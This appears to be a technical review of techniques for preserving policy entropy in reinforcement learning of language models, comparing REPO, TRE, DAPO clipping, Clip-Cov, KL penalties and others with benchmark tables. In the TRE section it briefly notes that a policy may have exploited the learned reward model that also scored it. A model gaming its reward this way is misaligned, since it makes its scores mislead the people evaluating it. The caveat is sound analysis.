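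REPO comes in two versions. REPO-D makes $\beta$ larger at positions where the normal update would lower entropy more, and Petrenko and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a bonus with that coefficient. Their experiments use REPO-R, which sets $\beta$ to $\zeta|A|$ and, for simplicity, replaces $L$ with the plain log-probability:

$$A' = A\,(1 - \zeta\log\pi(a)) \ \text{ if } A > 0, \qquad A' = A\,(1 + \zeta\log\pi(a)) \ \text{ if } A < 0$$

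If the factor for a wrong answer would become negative, REPO-R sets the advantage to zero. At the highest allowed strength, $\zeta = 0.05$, token A gets 1.02 times its usual credit in a right answer and C gets 1.17 times. In a wrong answer, A gets 0.98 times its usual penalty and C gets 0.83 times.

The strength of REPO-R depends on the answer's advantage, so it is no longer exactly an entropy bonus. This may make it safer, because REPO-R has no effect when every answer in a group fails, whereas an ordinary bonus keeps flattening the policy.

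The controller takes the average entropy in the first iteration as its target and starts with $\zeta = 0.001$. After each iteration, it doubles $\zeta$ if entropy is below the target and halves it if entropy is above. If $\zeta$ falls below 0.0001, the controller makes it negative, so that REPO-R lowers entropy, and then doubles the negative value while entropy stays above the target. $\zeta$ takes six doublings to rise from its starting value to its maximum and nine halvings to fall from the maximum to a negative value, so entropy can overshoot the target for several iterations.

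Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, and tested them on a normal set of tasks and a harder one. They also ran GRPO with an ordinary entropy bonus and the same kind of controller. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | 8B, normal | 8B, harder | 32B, normal | 32B, harder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
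| GRPO | 46 | 21 | 67 | 46 |
| GRPO with adaptive bonus | 48 | 26 | 71 | 49 |
| REPO-R | 49 | 25 | 73 | 54 |
| On-policy RLOO | 53 | 32 | 77 | 61 |

REPO-R beat GRPO in every column, but the ordinary bonus with a controller achieved most of that gain on the 8B model and at least a third of it on the 32B model. The largest difference between REPO-R and the controlled bonus was five points, on the harder tasks with the 32B model, where REPO-R's results had a standard deviation of six. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the controller. On-policy RLOO, which used no bonus, did better than both.

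REPO-R had no clear advantage over GRPO on competition maths. With the 8B model, it scored 45% on AIME 2024 and 34% on AIME 2025, compared with GRPO's 45% and 32%. With the 32B model, it scored 49% and 35%, slightly below GRPO's 51% and 36%.

### Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens

Even with a controller, the bonus can reward nonsense tokens. Trust region entropy (TRE), from Huang and colleagues, leaves them out of the calculation. At each position, it takes either the two most likely tokens or the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. It then applies a softmax to those tokens alone and rewards the entropy of the result. If the set contains only one token, there is no bonus.

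In the earlier example with 100,000 nonsense tokens, the 99% set contains A, B and C. TRE rewards the policy for spreading probability among these three and does not directly reward raising the logits of the rest. But the logits come from shared weights, so flattening the distribution over A, B and C can still make nonsense tokens more likely. If their combined probability reached 2%, the 99% set would include about half of them, and TRE would start to reward spreading probability to those tokens too.

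Always using two tokens avoids this but creates a bonus even where only one token makes sense. On Countdown, the two-token version lowered the average probability of the most likely token to about 0.67 midway through training. With the 99% version, this probability recovered to about 0.9, and with plain PPO it rose to 0.99.

Huang and colleagues also multiply the entropy by $\log V/\log n$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $n$ is the number of tokens in the set. This gives it the same maximum as entropy over the whole vocabulary. For a set of two tokens, the factor is about 17, so with the same coefficient TRE pushes much harder on the leading tokens than an ordinary bonus. Extra strength alone doesn't explain TRE's results, since an ordinary bonus with ten times the coefficient did badly on Countdown.

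The comparison used PPO and Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the 99% version of TRE with a coefficient of 0.001, and a method that trains only on high-entropy tokens.

| Task | PPO | PPO, high-entropy tokens only | PPO with TRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, 1.5B | 57.04% | 57.16% | 58.28% |
| MATH, 7B | 73.52% | 73.59% | 74.27% |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 64.12% | 62.82% | 66.96% |
| Countdown, 7B | 72.38% | 72.94% | 75.30% |
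| Preference reward, 1.5B | 3.24 | 3.32 | 3.88 |
| Preference reward, 7B | 2.88 | 2.85 | 3.03 |

TRE improved on PPO in all six cases. The large gain in preference reward for the 1.5B model needs some caution because the same learned reward model provided both the training signal and the test score. A reward of 3.88 is near the top of the reward model's calibrated range, so the policy may partly have learned to exploit the reward model. Huang and colleagues didn't examine this possibility.

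The gains on Countdown also depend on the size of the token set. With the 1.5B model, enlarging the set from 99% to 99.9% of the probability lowered accuracy from 66.96% to 65.7%. Enlarging it from the two most likely tokens to the ten most likely lowered accuracy from 66.28% to 65.04%. Both larger sets still beat plain PPO.

### Training only where reasoning branches

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, a 2025 paper, proposed using only high-entropy tokens for the policy update. Researchers call these forking tokens because they often mark places where the reasoning can go in different directions. Huang and colleagues' implementation of the method adds no entropy bonus. It ranks the tokens in a batch by the entropy of the distribution each came from, keeps the top 20%, and removes the rest from the loss.

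Most of the omitted tokens would have had little effect on the update. Suppose that in a 1,000-token answer, the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.99 at 800 positions and gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each at the other 200. By the gradient formula for logits, the 800 positions provide only about 14% of the total push on the sampled tokens. But about half of this 14% comes from the roughly eight positions where the model sampled an unlikely token. Some of these tokens may have spoiled the answer, and the method doesn't penalize them.

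In the outside test by Huang and colleagues, the method improved on PPO in four of six cases, but by at most 0.6 percentage points on the tasks measured by accuracy. On Countdown, it lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy by 1.3 points. The benefit was not consistent, though the test covered only Qwen2.5 models and PPO.

Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, warn that removing low-entropy tokens from the loss may make training unstable. Their method, SENT, keeps these tokens and adds a KL penalty to limit how much the policy changes on them. The penalty is stronger for tokens with a high covariance between advantage and likelihood, which contribute most to the fall in entropy.

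SENT also orders the training problems by *semantic entropy*. It samples several answers to each problem, groups those with the same final result, and computes entropy over the groups, so different wordings of the same result don't raise it. Training starts with problems on which the model's answers mostly agree, then moves to those where they differ. Cao and colleagues report better results than other entropy-based methods on six benchmarks, with models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Because SENT changes both the loss and the order of the problems, its overall score doesn't show how much the token penalty helps.

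### Different strengths for right and wrong answers

Limiting a bonus to plausible tokens still rewards variety in wrong answers. Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, instead give right and wrong answers separate settings and use no entropy term. For a group in which a share $p$ of answers is right, their method, AsymGRPO, sets the advantages to

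$$A_{\text{right}} = \Big(\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)^{\beta_+}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{\beta_-}$$

Setting both exponents to 0.5 gives GRPO, while setting both to 0 gives every right answer +1 and every wrong one −1. Gu and colleagues started with both at 0 and raised one at a time to 0.5. Raising only the exponent for right answers kept entropy higher and increased average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 53.7% to 55.3%. Raising only the exponent for wrong answers lowered entropy but also increased accuracy, to 54.5%. They conclude that the first change preserves "productive" entropy and the second removes "noisy" entropy.

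A simpler explanation for the change in entropy is that each setting mainly changes how much weight a prompt gets. On-policy updates from right and wrong answers to a prompt point in the same direction on average (leaving aside answer length), so only the gap between the two advantages matters in large groups. Changing the advantage of only the right answers doubles the weight of a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 and reduces the weight of one at 0.9 by a third. Changing the advantage of only the wrong answers does the reverse. Since Cui and colleagues found that easy prompts have a higher covariance, giving them less weight should slow the fall in entropy, and giving them more should speed it up. The experiments don't separate this effect from a difference between the entropy of right and wrong answers.

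The best settings for Qwen3-4B were $\beta_+ = 0.9$ and $\beta_- = 0.4$. By the same calculation, these settings multiply a prompt's GRPO weight by about 2.3 when its pass rate is 0.1 and by about 0.8 when its pass rate is 0.9.

| Method, Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 56.50% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 57.52% |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 58.75% |
| AsymGRPO, equal exponents | 57.14% |
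| AsymGRPO | 59.36% |

AsymGRPO also beat GRPO by 2.1 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.3 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. But it is sensitive to its settings. Raising $\beta_-$ from 0.4 to 0.5 on Qwen3-4B lowered accuracy to 56.64%, which removed nearly all of the gain. Gu and colleagues compared settings by their average benchmark accuracy, so chance probably raised the best result somewhat.

### Extra credit for unusual answers

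ExPPO (exploration-preserving policy optimization), from Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, distinguishes between answers that got the same reward. It measures how unusual each answer is by its average negative log-probability per token, compared with the rest of its group. A squashing function turns this into a score $u$ between −1 and 1, where positive values mean more unusual. The new advantage is

$$\hat{A} = A + \lambda\,|A|\,g\,u$$

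If a share $\rho$ of the group is right, $g$ is $1-\rho$ for unusual answers and $\rho$ for common ones. The method then rescales the advantages so that their absolute values add up to the same total as before. Take a group of 16 with four right answers, and set $\lambda$ to its maximum of 1. For answers one standard deviation more or less unusual than average, the advantages before rescaling are:

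| Answer | GRPO | ExPPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, unusual | +1.73 | +2.72 |
| Right, common | +1.73 | +1.40 |
| Wrong, unusual | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, common | −0.58 | −0.69 |

ExPPO accounts for uncertainty in failed answers by penalizing an unusual mistake less than a common one. Unlike an entropy bonus, it never gives a wrong answer a positive advantage, and it has no effect on groups where every answer gets the same reward.

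Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup trained Qwen2.5-7B for 900 steps with each method. The first two columns show how often at least one of 4 to 16 answers was right, with the first averaged over four maths benchmarks and the second over four tests of general knowledge, science and safety. The other two columns come from a puzzle with many valid solutions, in which the model must find numbers of coins that add up to a given value.

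| | Maths | Other subjects | Coin puzzle, accuracy | Distinct right solutions in 128 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 44.9% | 76.0% | | |
| GRPO | 38.1% | 59.5% | 6.5% | 1.8 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 41.1% | 67.7% | 9.7% | 1.9 |
| REPO-R | 43.5% | 62.2% | 15.4% | 3.6 |
| ExPPO | 46.1% | 77.0% | 33.5% | 4.2 |

ExPPO had the highest score in every column. But its maths score was only 1.3 points above the untrained model's, which is less than the variation between repeated tests. Its lead over GRPO therefore comes mostly from avoiding the loss in coverage that GRPO caused. On the coin puzzle, two correct solutions to the same problem differed about as often with REPO-R as with ExPPO (56.1% and 56.3%), so ExPPO found more distinct solutions largely because more of its answers were correct.

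The same experiment is an outside test of REPO-R and reproduces its advantage over GRPO on a different model and different tasks. The evidence is limited because the developers of a competing method ran the experiment and trained this model only once with each method. They also trained a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, three times with each of four methods, but did not include plain GRPO. At least one answer was right on 25.7% of maths problems with ExPPO and 21.9% with REPO-R. The gains for TRE, AsymGRPO and ExPPO come from the papers that introduced them.

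## Can changes to the clipped update preserve entropy without a bonus?

Changing the clipped update alters which tokens the model learns from, without giving training a second goal as an entropy bonus does. The usual limits on the probability ratio, 0.8 and 1.2, are the same for every token, but they mainly restrict rare ones.

### A wider upper limit

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two tokens that lead to right answers. The upper clipping limit stops a token that starts at a probability of 1% from rising above about 1.2%, but a token that starts at 90% never reaches the limit and can rise to 99.9%. In the paper's experiments, the tokens that reached the limit had an average probability below 20%.

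The limit applies to one batch of rollouts, and the next batch starts from the new probability. A token that starts at 1% and reaches the limit ten times in a row ends at 6.2%. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28, which would take the same token to 11.8%. This compounding helps explain why such a small change had a large effect on final entropy in the experiments by Jin and colleagues. In practice the rise takes longer, because a group of 16 answers has only a 15% chance of containing a choice whose probability is 1%.

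DAPO leaves the lower limit at 0.8, since loosening it would let training push rare tokens towards zero.

The effect on accuracy is smaller and less consistent than the effect on entropy. Adding the wider limit raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%, while the complete DAPO recipe raised it from 30% to 50%. Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50%, though the techniques were added one after another, so each gain may depend on the order. In the AsymGRPO comparison on Qwen3-4B, a wider upper limit added 2.3 points to GRPO's average, but in Jin and colleagues' runs it led to a 1.0-point drop.

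### Opposite effects of the two limits

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of clipping from that of the reward. They began with random rewards, where a coin flip decides whether an answer counts as right. Each sampled token's probability is then equally likely to be pushed up or down, and without clipping the average first-order change in entropy is zero.

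The upper clipping limit removes some updates that would make rare tokens more likely, which lowers entropy. The lower limit removes some updates that would make them less likely, which raises entropy.

In experiments with the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the upper limit had the larger effect and entropy fell. This is partly because the clipped objective multiplies each token's gradient by its probability ratio, so the upper limit removes gradients weighted above 1.2 and the lower limit removes only those weighted below 0.8. The upper limit is also closer to 1 in relative terms, since a token reaches it after a 20% increase in probability, while a token that has fallen to 0.8 of its old probability needs a 25% increase to recover.

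The proof requires one token to hold most of the probability at each position, which is usually true of a pretrained model. When Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, the top token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. A freshly initialized model has a nearly uniform distribution, and its entropy stayed roughly constant under random rewards.

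The proof also assumes separate logits for each context. To test the result in a real network, Park and colleagues copied the complete training state after one update and ran the next update four times, with neither limit, only the upper, only the lower, and both. The upper limit alone lowered entropy by 0.0016 nats, and the lower limit alone raised it by 0.0005 nats. Each limit changed entropy in the same direction when the other was also on.

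Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also find that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards. The covariance formula does not capture this effect, because random advantages are unrelated to token probabilities and the formula omits clipping. Chen and colleagues conclude that the clipping bias carries no meaningful learning signal of its own.

With real rewards, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times under each clipping rule. The table shows averages over four maths benchmarks.

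| Clipping | Pass@32 | Single-answer accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both limits | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |

Without the upper clipping limit, the model solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32), with almost the same single-answer accuracy. But the standard deviation of pass@32 on MATH-500 across runs rose from 1.2 to 11.3 points, which suggests one run did much worse than the others. Entropy still fell without the upper limit, so clipping is only one cause of the decline.

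### Rounding errors at the limits

Petrenko and colleagues found that the number format used in training can also affect which tokens reach a clipping limit. Common training software rounds the model's outputs to bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values but stores only two or three significant digits. It then computes the ratio as the exponential of the new log-probability minus the old one. Because the exponential curves upwards, errors that average to zero in the log-probabilities still raise the average ratio.

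In their measurements, rounding made tokens reach the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often. This has the opposite effect to DAPO's change and lowers entropy.

If the two rounding errors are independent, the average upward bias is less than 0.01% for a token with a probability of 1%. The coarseness of the format probably matters more. Between probabilities of about 0.03% and 1.8%, neighboring log-probabilities in bfloat16 are 0.031 apart, so the measured ratio moves in steps of about 3%. No step falls exactly on the clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Half of these tokens are measured as past the upper limit when their true ratio is only 1.19, but half are measured as past the lower limit only when it has fallen to 0.79. Rare tokens therefore tend to be clipped slightly early when their probability rises and slightly late when it falls, both of which work against them.

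The remedy is to keep the model's outputs and the ratio in full precision. Petrenko and colleagues did this and also switched the rest of training from bfloat16 to float16, which stores more digits and brings the learner's probabilities closer to the sampler's. With both changes, entropy rose rapidly in a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B where it had previously collapsed. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

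Petrenko and colleagues infer that some earlier reports of entropy collapse may describe numerical errors rather than properties of the algorithms. This doubt applies most to studies that compare clipping limits or reuse each batch for many updates, because the rounded ratio determines which tokens still contribute to the update. For example, a study that finds collapse with DAPO's limits may have trained with limits less favorable to rare tokens than the stated 0.8 and 1.28.

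Rounding can't explain every case of entropy loss. With a single on-policy update per batch, all true ratios are 1 and clipping has no effect, yet Jin and colleagues' model lost about two thirds of its entropy under those conditions.

### Entropy that keeps rising

Widening the upper clipping limit doesn't set a target for entropy, so entropy can also rise too far. Petrenko and colleagues saw entropy grow uncontrollably in some DAPO runs on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. The DAPO team found that a slow rise in entropy accompanied better performance, but they associated excessive entropy with gibberish and repetition.

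ADAPO (adaptive DAPO), from Petrenko and colleagues, adjusts the upper clipping limit during training. It keeps the lower limit at 0.8 and starts the upper limit at 1.28, a margin of 0.28 above 1. After each iteration, it compares entropy with its level in the first iteration. It multiplies the margin by 1.05 if entropy is too low and by 0.95 if entropy is too high, keeping the margin between 0.20 and 0.32.

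The margin reaches its maximum after three increases and its minimum after seven decreases. At the minimum, the limits are symmetric again, so ADAPO relies on the fact that symmetric clipping tends to lower entropy. Petrenko and colleagues report that ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than DAPO. On-policy RLOO still did best overall. After the switch to float16, its best 32-billion-parameter checkpoint completed 79% of the normal AppWorld tasks and 71% of the harder ones.

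*Scaling Up RL* (2025) compares a wider upper clipping limit with an entropy bonus that switches on when entropy is below a target. Both eased entropy collapse. The adaptive bonus was more flexible but required careful calibration of the target.

Another option is to clip whole answers. GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) takes the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios and limits it to between 0.9997 and 1.0004. These limits compound over the length of the answer, so the probability of a 1,000-token answer can rise by a factor of 1.49 or fall to 0.74 of its old value before clipping applies. A rare token can therefore gain more than 28% in a single round if the other tokens hardly change. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, GSPO retained considerably more entropy than GRPO.

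### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues target the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. They score each sampled token by multiplying two differences, its log-probability minus the batch average and its advantage minus the batch average. A high positive score means that the update is likely to lower entropy. Cao and colleagues describe how the two methods use the score:

- Clip-Cov selects tokens with scores between two bounds, picks a small number of them at random, and removes them from the gradient.
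- KL-Cov ranks all tokens by score and applies a KL penalty to a small share at the top, which holds back their change without blocking it.

Suppose the average log-probability in a batch is −0.3 and the average advantage is 0. The scores are then:

| Probability of the token | In a right answer (advantage +1) | In a wrong answer (advantage −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1% | −4.3 | +4.3 |

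A likely token in a right answer has a positive score, but not a high one, because even a token with probability 1 is only 0.3 above the average. The highest scores go to rare tokens in wrong answers. Both methods therefore act partly as a selective lower limit that stops training from eliminating rare tokens just because they appeared in wrong answers.

Measurements in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) fit this calculation. Within wrong answers, the tokens in the top 1% by score accounted for 70% to 93% of the total positive covariance, compared with 5% to 13% within right answers. (These ranges leave out one method, for which ties made the top group much larger than 1%.)

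Cui and colleagues report their results in *Recipe* (2025), their guide to running the methods in the training library verl. The averages cover seven maths benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen2.5-32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| GRPO with a wider upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
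| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

The gains over GRPO are about 2 points on the smaller model, and 4.5 and 6.4 points on the larger one. Widening the upper limit achieved most of KL-Cov's improvement on AIME 2024 but lost 7 points on MATH-500.

The published averages don't equal the unweighted means of the seven scores. For the 32B model, the unweighted means are 45.2 for GRPO, 46.5 for the wider limit, 50.6 for Clip-Cov and 51.6 for KL-Cov, the same order as in the published averages. For the 7B model, however, using unweighted means would put Clip-Cov ahead of KL-Cov, at 41.7 against 41.1. Clip-Cov also scored slightly below GRPO on AMC, another competition test, at both model sizes, although the guide claims improvements on every benchmark.

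#### A Clip-Cov run that failed

Yu, Li and Wu compared six training methods on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. On the smaller model, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy of the six, 27.8% compared with 24.4% for GRPO. On the larger model, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero.

During the same 400 steps, answers grew until they reached the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Clip-Cov can't help once every answer in a group fails, because it only removes tokens from an update and adds nothing to it. Yu, Li and Wu suggest that this made the failure self-reinforcing, which would explain why the model didn't recover but not why its answers became so long.

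Each model was trained only once per method, updating only a small set of added weights, so a single failure is weak evidence of how often Clip-Cov breaks down. The results table also gives 72.8% accuracy for the checkpoint at step 3,600, without explaining the difference from 60.8%. By either figure, the model lost nearly all its accuracy within 400 steps, and checking average entropy alone might not have caught this in time.

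### Changing the weight of right answers

*Positive-advantage reweighting*, from Jin and colleagues, multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight λ between 0 and 1. At 0, the model learns only from below-average answers, and at 1, training is ordinary GRPO. They tested three schedules:

- The stage-based version keeps λ at 0 for the first half of training and raises it steadily to 1 in the second half.
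- The epoch-wise version raises λ from 0 to 1 in equal steps, one for each pass through the data.
- The entropy-guided version starts at 0, then raises λ by 0.05 when entropy is above a target and lowers it by 0.05 when entropy is below.

The entropy-guided version held entropy near its target of 0.2. QwenLong-L1.5, a model for long texts, uses the opposite adjustment. According to Jin and colleagues, its training sometimes leaves out answers with negative advantages, depending on the policy's entropy.

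Jin and colleagues also independently tested Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths benchmarks. "Random removal" excludes a small random selection of tokens with positive advantages.

| Method | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 44.99% | 71.26% |
| Wider upper limit | 0.539 | 43.96% | 73.80% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 44.96% | 75.83% |
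| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.54% | 74.43% |
| Random removal | 0.058 | 44.88% | 73.13% |
| Reweighting, entropy-guided | 0.187 | 45.66% | 73.19% |

Neither Clip-Cov nor KL-Cov improved average accuracy here, although Cui and colleagues measured a gain of about 2 points on a different 7B model. Both increased pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. Random removal matched Clip-Cov's average accuracy, so choosing tokens by covariance did not help on that measure, but Clip-Cov's pass@64 was 2.7 points higher. Reweighting had the highest average accuracy in the table, though it was only 0.7 points above GRPO's. The other two schedules scored 44.85% and 45.05%.

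### What a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty also keeps answers varied by holding the policy close to the starting model. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Right answers with the same reward therefore keep their starting proportions relative to each other. Policy-gradient training without the penalty tends to widen the gaps between their probabilities.

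The penalty also keeps nonsense tokens unlikely, but it preserves the starting model's blind spots too. For a right-or-wrong reward, the best policy under the penalty has a pass rate of

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $p$ is the starting pass rate. This assumes that training doesn't divide the reward by its standard deviation.

| Starting pass rate | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
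| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | almost 100% | 99% | 88% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 89% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 13% | 0.7% |

The penalty limits the pass rate mainly on hard prompts. At $\beta = 0.2$, it hardly affects a problem the model already solves half the time, but it caps the pass rate at 13% for a problem that starts at 0.1%. At DeepSeek-R1-Zero's $\beta$ of 0.001, the formula puts practically no limit on the pass rate.

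Like Mistral, the DAPO team left the penalty out because the policy can move far from the starting model anyway. Petrenko and colleagues cite several studies in which the penalty limited how much the policy could learn. They also list two compromises from other groups, exempting some tokens from the penalty and periodically replacing the reference model with a newer one.

A KL penalty doesn't remove the clipping bias either. Park and colleagues found that the upper and lower clipping limits still had opposite effects on entropy when the loss included a KL term. They say that ProRL, a 2025 method for unusually long training runs, combines a KL penalty with a wider upper limit to keep entropy stable.

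## Does higher entropy lead to better models?

Adaptive bonuses and asymmetric clipping can keep policy entropy from collapsing, but this is useful only if it produces better models. This is hard to test because nearly every method that changes entropy also changes which answers the model learns from.

Petrenko and colleagues make the most detailed case for high entropy. For each checkpoint of their Qwen3 runs, they calculated *accumulated entropy*, the sum of policy entropy over training so far. For example, two runs might both start at 0.4 nats and end at 0.1, but one drops after the first quarter of training and the other after the third. Adding up one value per quarter gives 0.7 for the first run and 1.3 for the second.

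Checkpoints with higher accumulated entropy had higher test accuracy, and the relationship was stronger on AppWorld than on AIME. Runs that differed in entropy only in the last steps had about the same accuracy. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that entropy during training matters more than entropy at the end.

Part of this correlation would appear even if entropy had no effect on accuracy. Entropy is never negative, so its accumulated total grows with every step, and accuracy usually grows too. Early and late checkpoints of a single run would therefore show a positive correlation. Comparing each method's best checkpoint avoids much of this problem. The table shows the change in entropy from the starting policy to that checkpoint for the 32-billion-parameter model.

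| Method | AppWorld, change in entropy | AppWorld, normal tasks | AIME, change in entropy | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO | −36% | 77% | +28% | 53% |
| GRPO | −57% | 67% | +40% | 51% |
| REPO-R | +7% | 73% | +117% | 49% |
| ADAPO | +102% | 78% | +198% | 46% |
| DAPO | +298% | 73% | +519% | 43% |

On AppWorld, methods that kept more entropy tended to do better. Across the eight methods tested, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the score on normal tasks is about 0.66 for this model and 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter one. On AIME, the opposite holds for the larger model, where methods that raised entropy more always scored lower.

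Petrenko and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's developers had already optimized it heavily for problems like AIME, while AppWorld requires more exploration. This could explain why extra entropy didn't help on AIME, but not why DAPO scored eight points lower than GRPO. Answers that explored more may have run into the limit of 4,096 tokens, though the experiments don't test this. Even on AppWorld, more entropy wasn't always better. DAPO's entropy almost quadrupled, but it scored below RLOO, whose entropy fell by more than a third.

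### Learning a second task

Petrenko and colleagues also tested whether a model that has lost its entropy can still learn a new task. They trained Qwen3-8B on either competition maths or AppWorld, using GRPO, DAPO or REPO-R. They then took the best checkpoint from each run and continued training on the other task, with three random seeds.

The GRPO models did much worse on the second task in both directions. The DAPO and REPO-R models started that task with plenty of entropy and kept exploring, and REPO-R retained its ability to learn especially well.

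This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers chose the training method and then measured later learning. Poor results on the first task can't explain the gap for models that started with maths, since GRPO and REPO-R had done equally well on AIME 2024.

But the models differed in training method as well as entropy. Each model seems to have kept its own method for the second task, and GRPO was the weakest of the three on AppWorld even without earlier maths training. On the normal tasks, it scored three points below REPO-R and five below DAPO, so some of the gap would probably have appeared anyway. Using one method for every model in the second stage would separate the effect of the starting policy from the effect of the later updates. Reheating a collapsed GRPO model before the second task would test the role of entropy more directly.

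### Good accuracy with almost no entropy

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu et al.) compares six training methods using the same 8,000 problems and sampling settings. The methods ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy but ended with one of the lowest entropies. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training, but its average accuracy was 4.4 points lower. On the 7-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov had the highest average accuracy.

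The clearest counterexample to the idea that higher entropy leads to better models is GTPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. The entropy of the model trained with GTPO was close to zero after a quarter of training. The table shows results on MATH-500 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Another variant, EP-GRPO, adjusts advantages according to token entropy.

| Method | Single-answer accuracy | Pass@64 | Variety of solutions kept |
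| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

GTPO's single-answer accuracy was only 0.8 points below GRPO's and higher than KL-Cov's. However, these scores come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Two policies that rank the same token first at every position give the same answers, no matter how much their entropies differ. So entropy can affect these scores only by changing what the model learns during training.

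Pass@64 does depend on how varied the samples are, and GTPO had the lowest pass@64 and kept the least variety among its correct solutions. To measure this variety, Yu and colleagues grouped valid correct solutions by their main strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, the exponential of the entropy over the groups. Two equally common strategies count as 2, while a split of 90% to 10% counts as about 1.4. The last column compares this number with its value before training.

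The five methods rank in the same order by variety of strategies as by pass@64. On the smaller model, the rank correlation across six methods was 0.81. Yu and colleagues call this result exploratory, and it rests on single training runs. It suggests that GTPO's low entropy mainly hurt its performance over repeated attempts, but it doesn't show that the loss of strategies caused the lower pass@64.

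### Starting with more entropy

Researchers can also study entropy by varying it before reinforcement learning begins. Many models first get a *warm start*, a round of training in which a student model learns from the output of a stronger teacher. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answers itself and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Distillation can leave more entropy because the teacher's probabilities can support several tokens at each position, while supervised fine-tuning gives a single target token.

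Shen (2026), in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that solves geometry problems from images. One started from distillation and two from different versions of supervised fine-tuning, and all three then trained with similar GRPO settings.

| | Distillation | Fine-tuning for geometry | Fine-tuning for other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
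| Entropy during reinforcement learning | 0.07 to 0.16 | 0.015 to 0.04 | 0.015 to 0.04 |
| Pass@16 before reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| Pass@16 after it | 73.4% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Best single-answer accuracy | 53.6% | 53.8% | 53.1% |

The distilled model had several times as much entropy throughout the run and at first had the highest pass@16. After reinforcement learning, the three models did not clearly differ in pass@16 or single-answer accuracy. The difference in entropy may also have come from the training data, because distillation used all 2,101 training problems, while supervised fine-tuning used only the 807 the teacher had solved. Shen also had no independent repeats of the training runs.

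In a larger comparison, the warm start with more entropy did lead to higher final scores. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained models to answer health and science questions. During reinforcement learning, a language model judged each answer against a list of criteria. The teacher saw these criteria in both kinds of warm start. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, the final scores on a scale with a maximum of 1 were:

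| Model | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.612 | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.607 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.526 | 0.634 |

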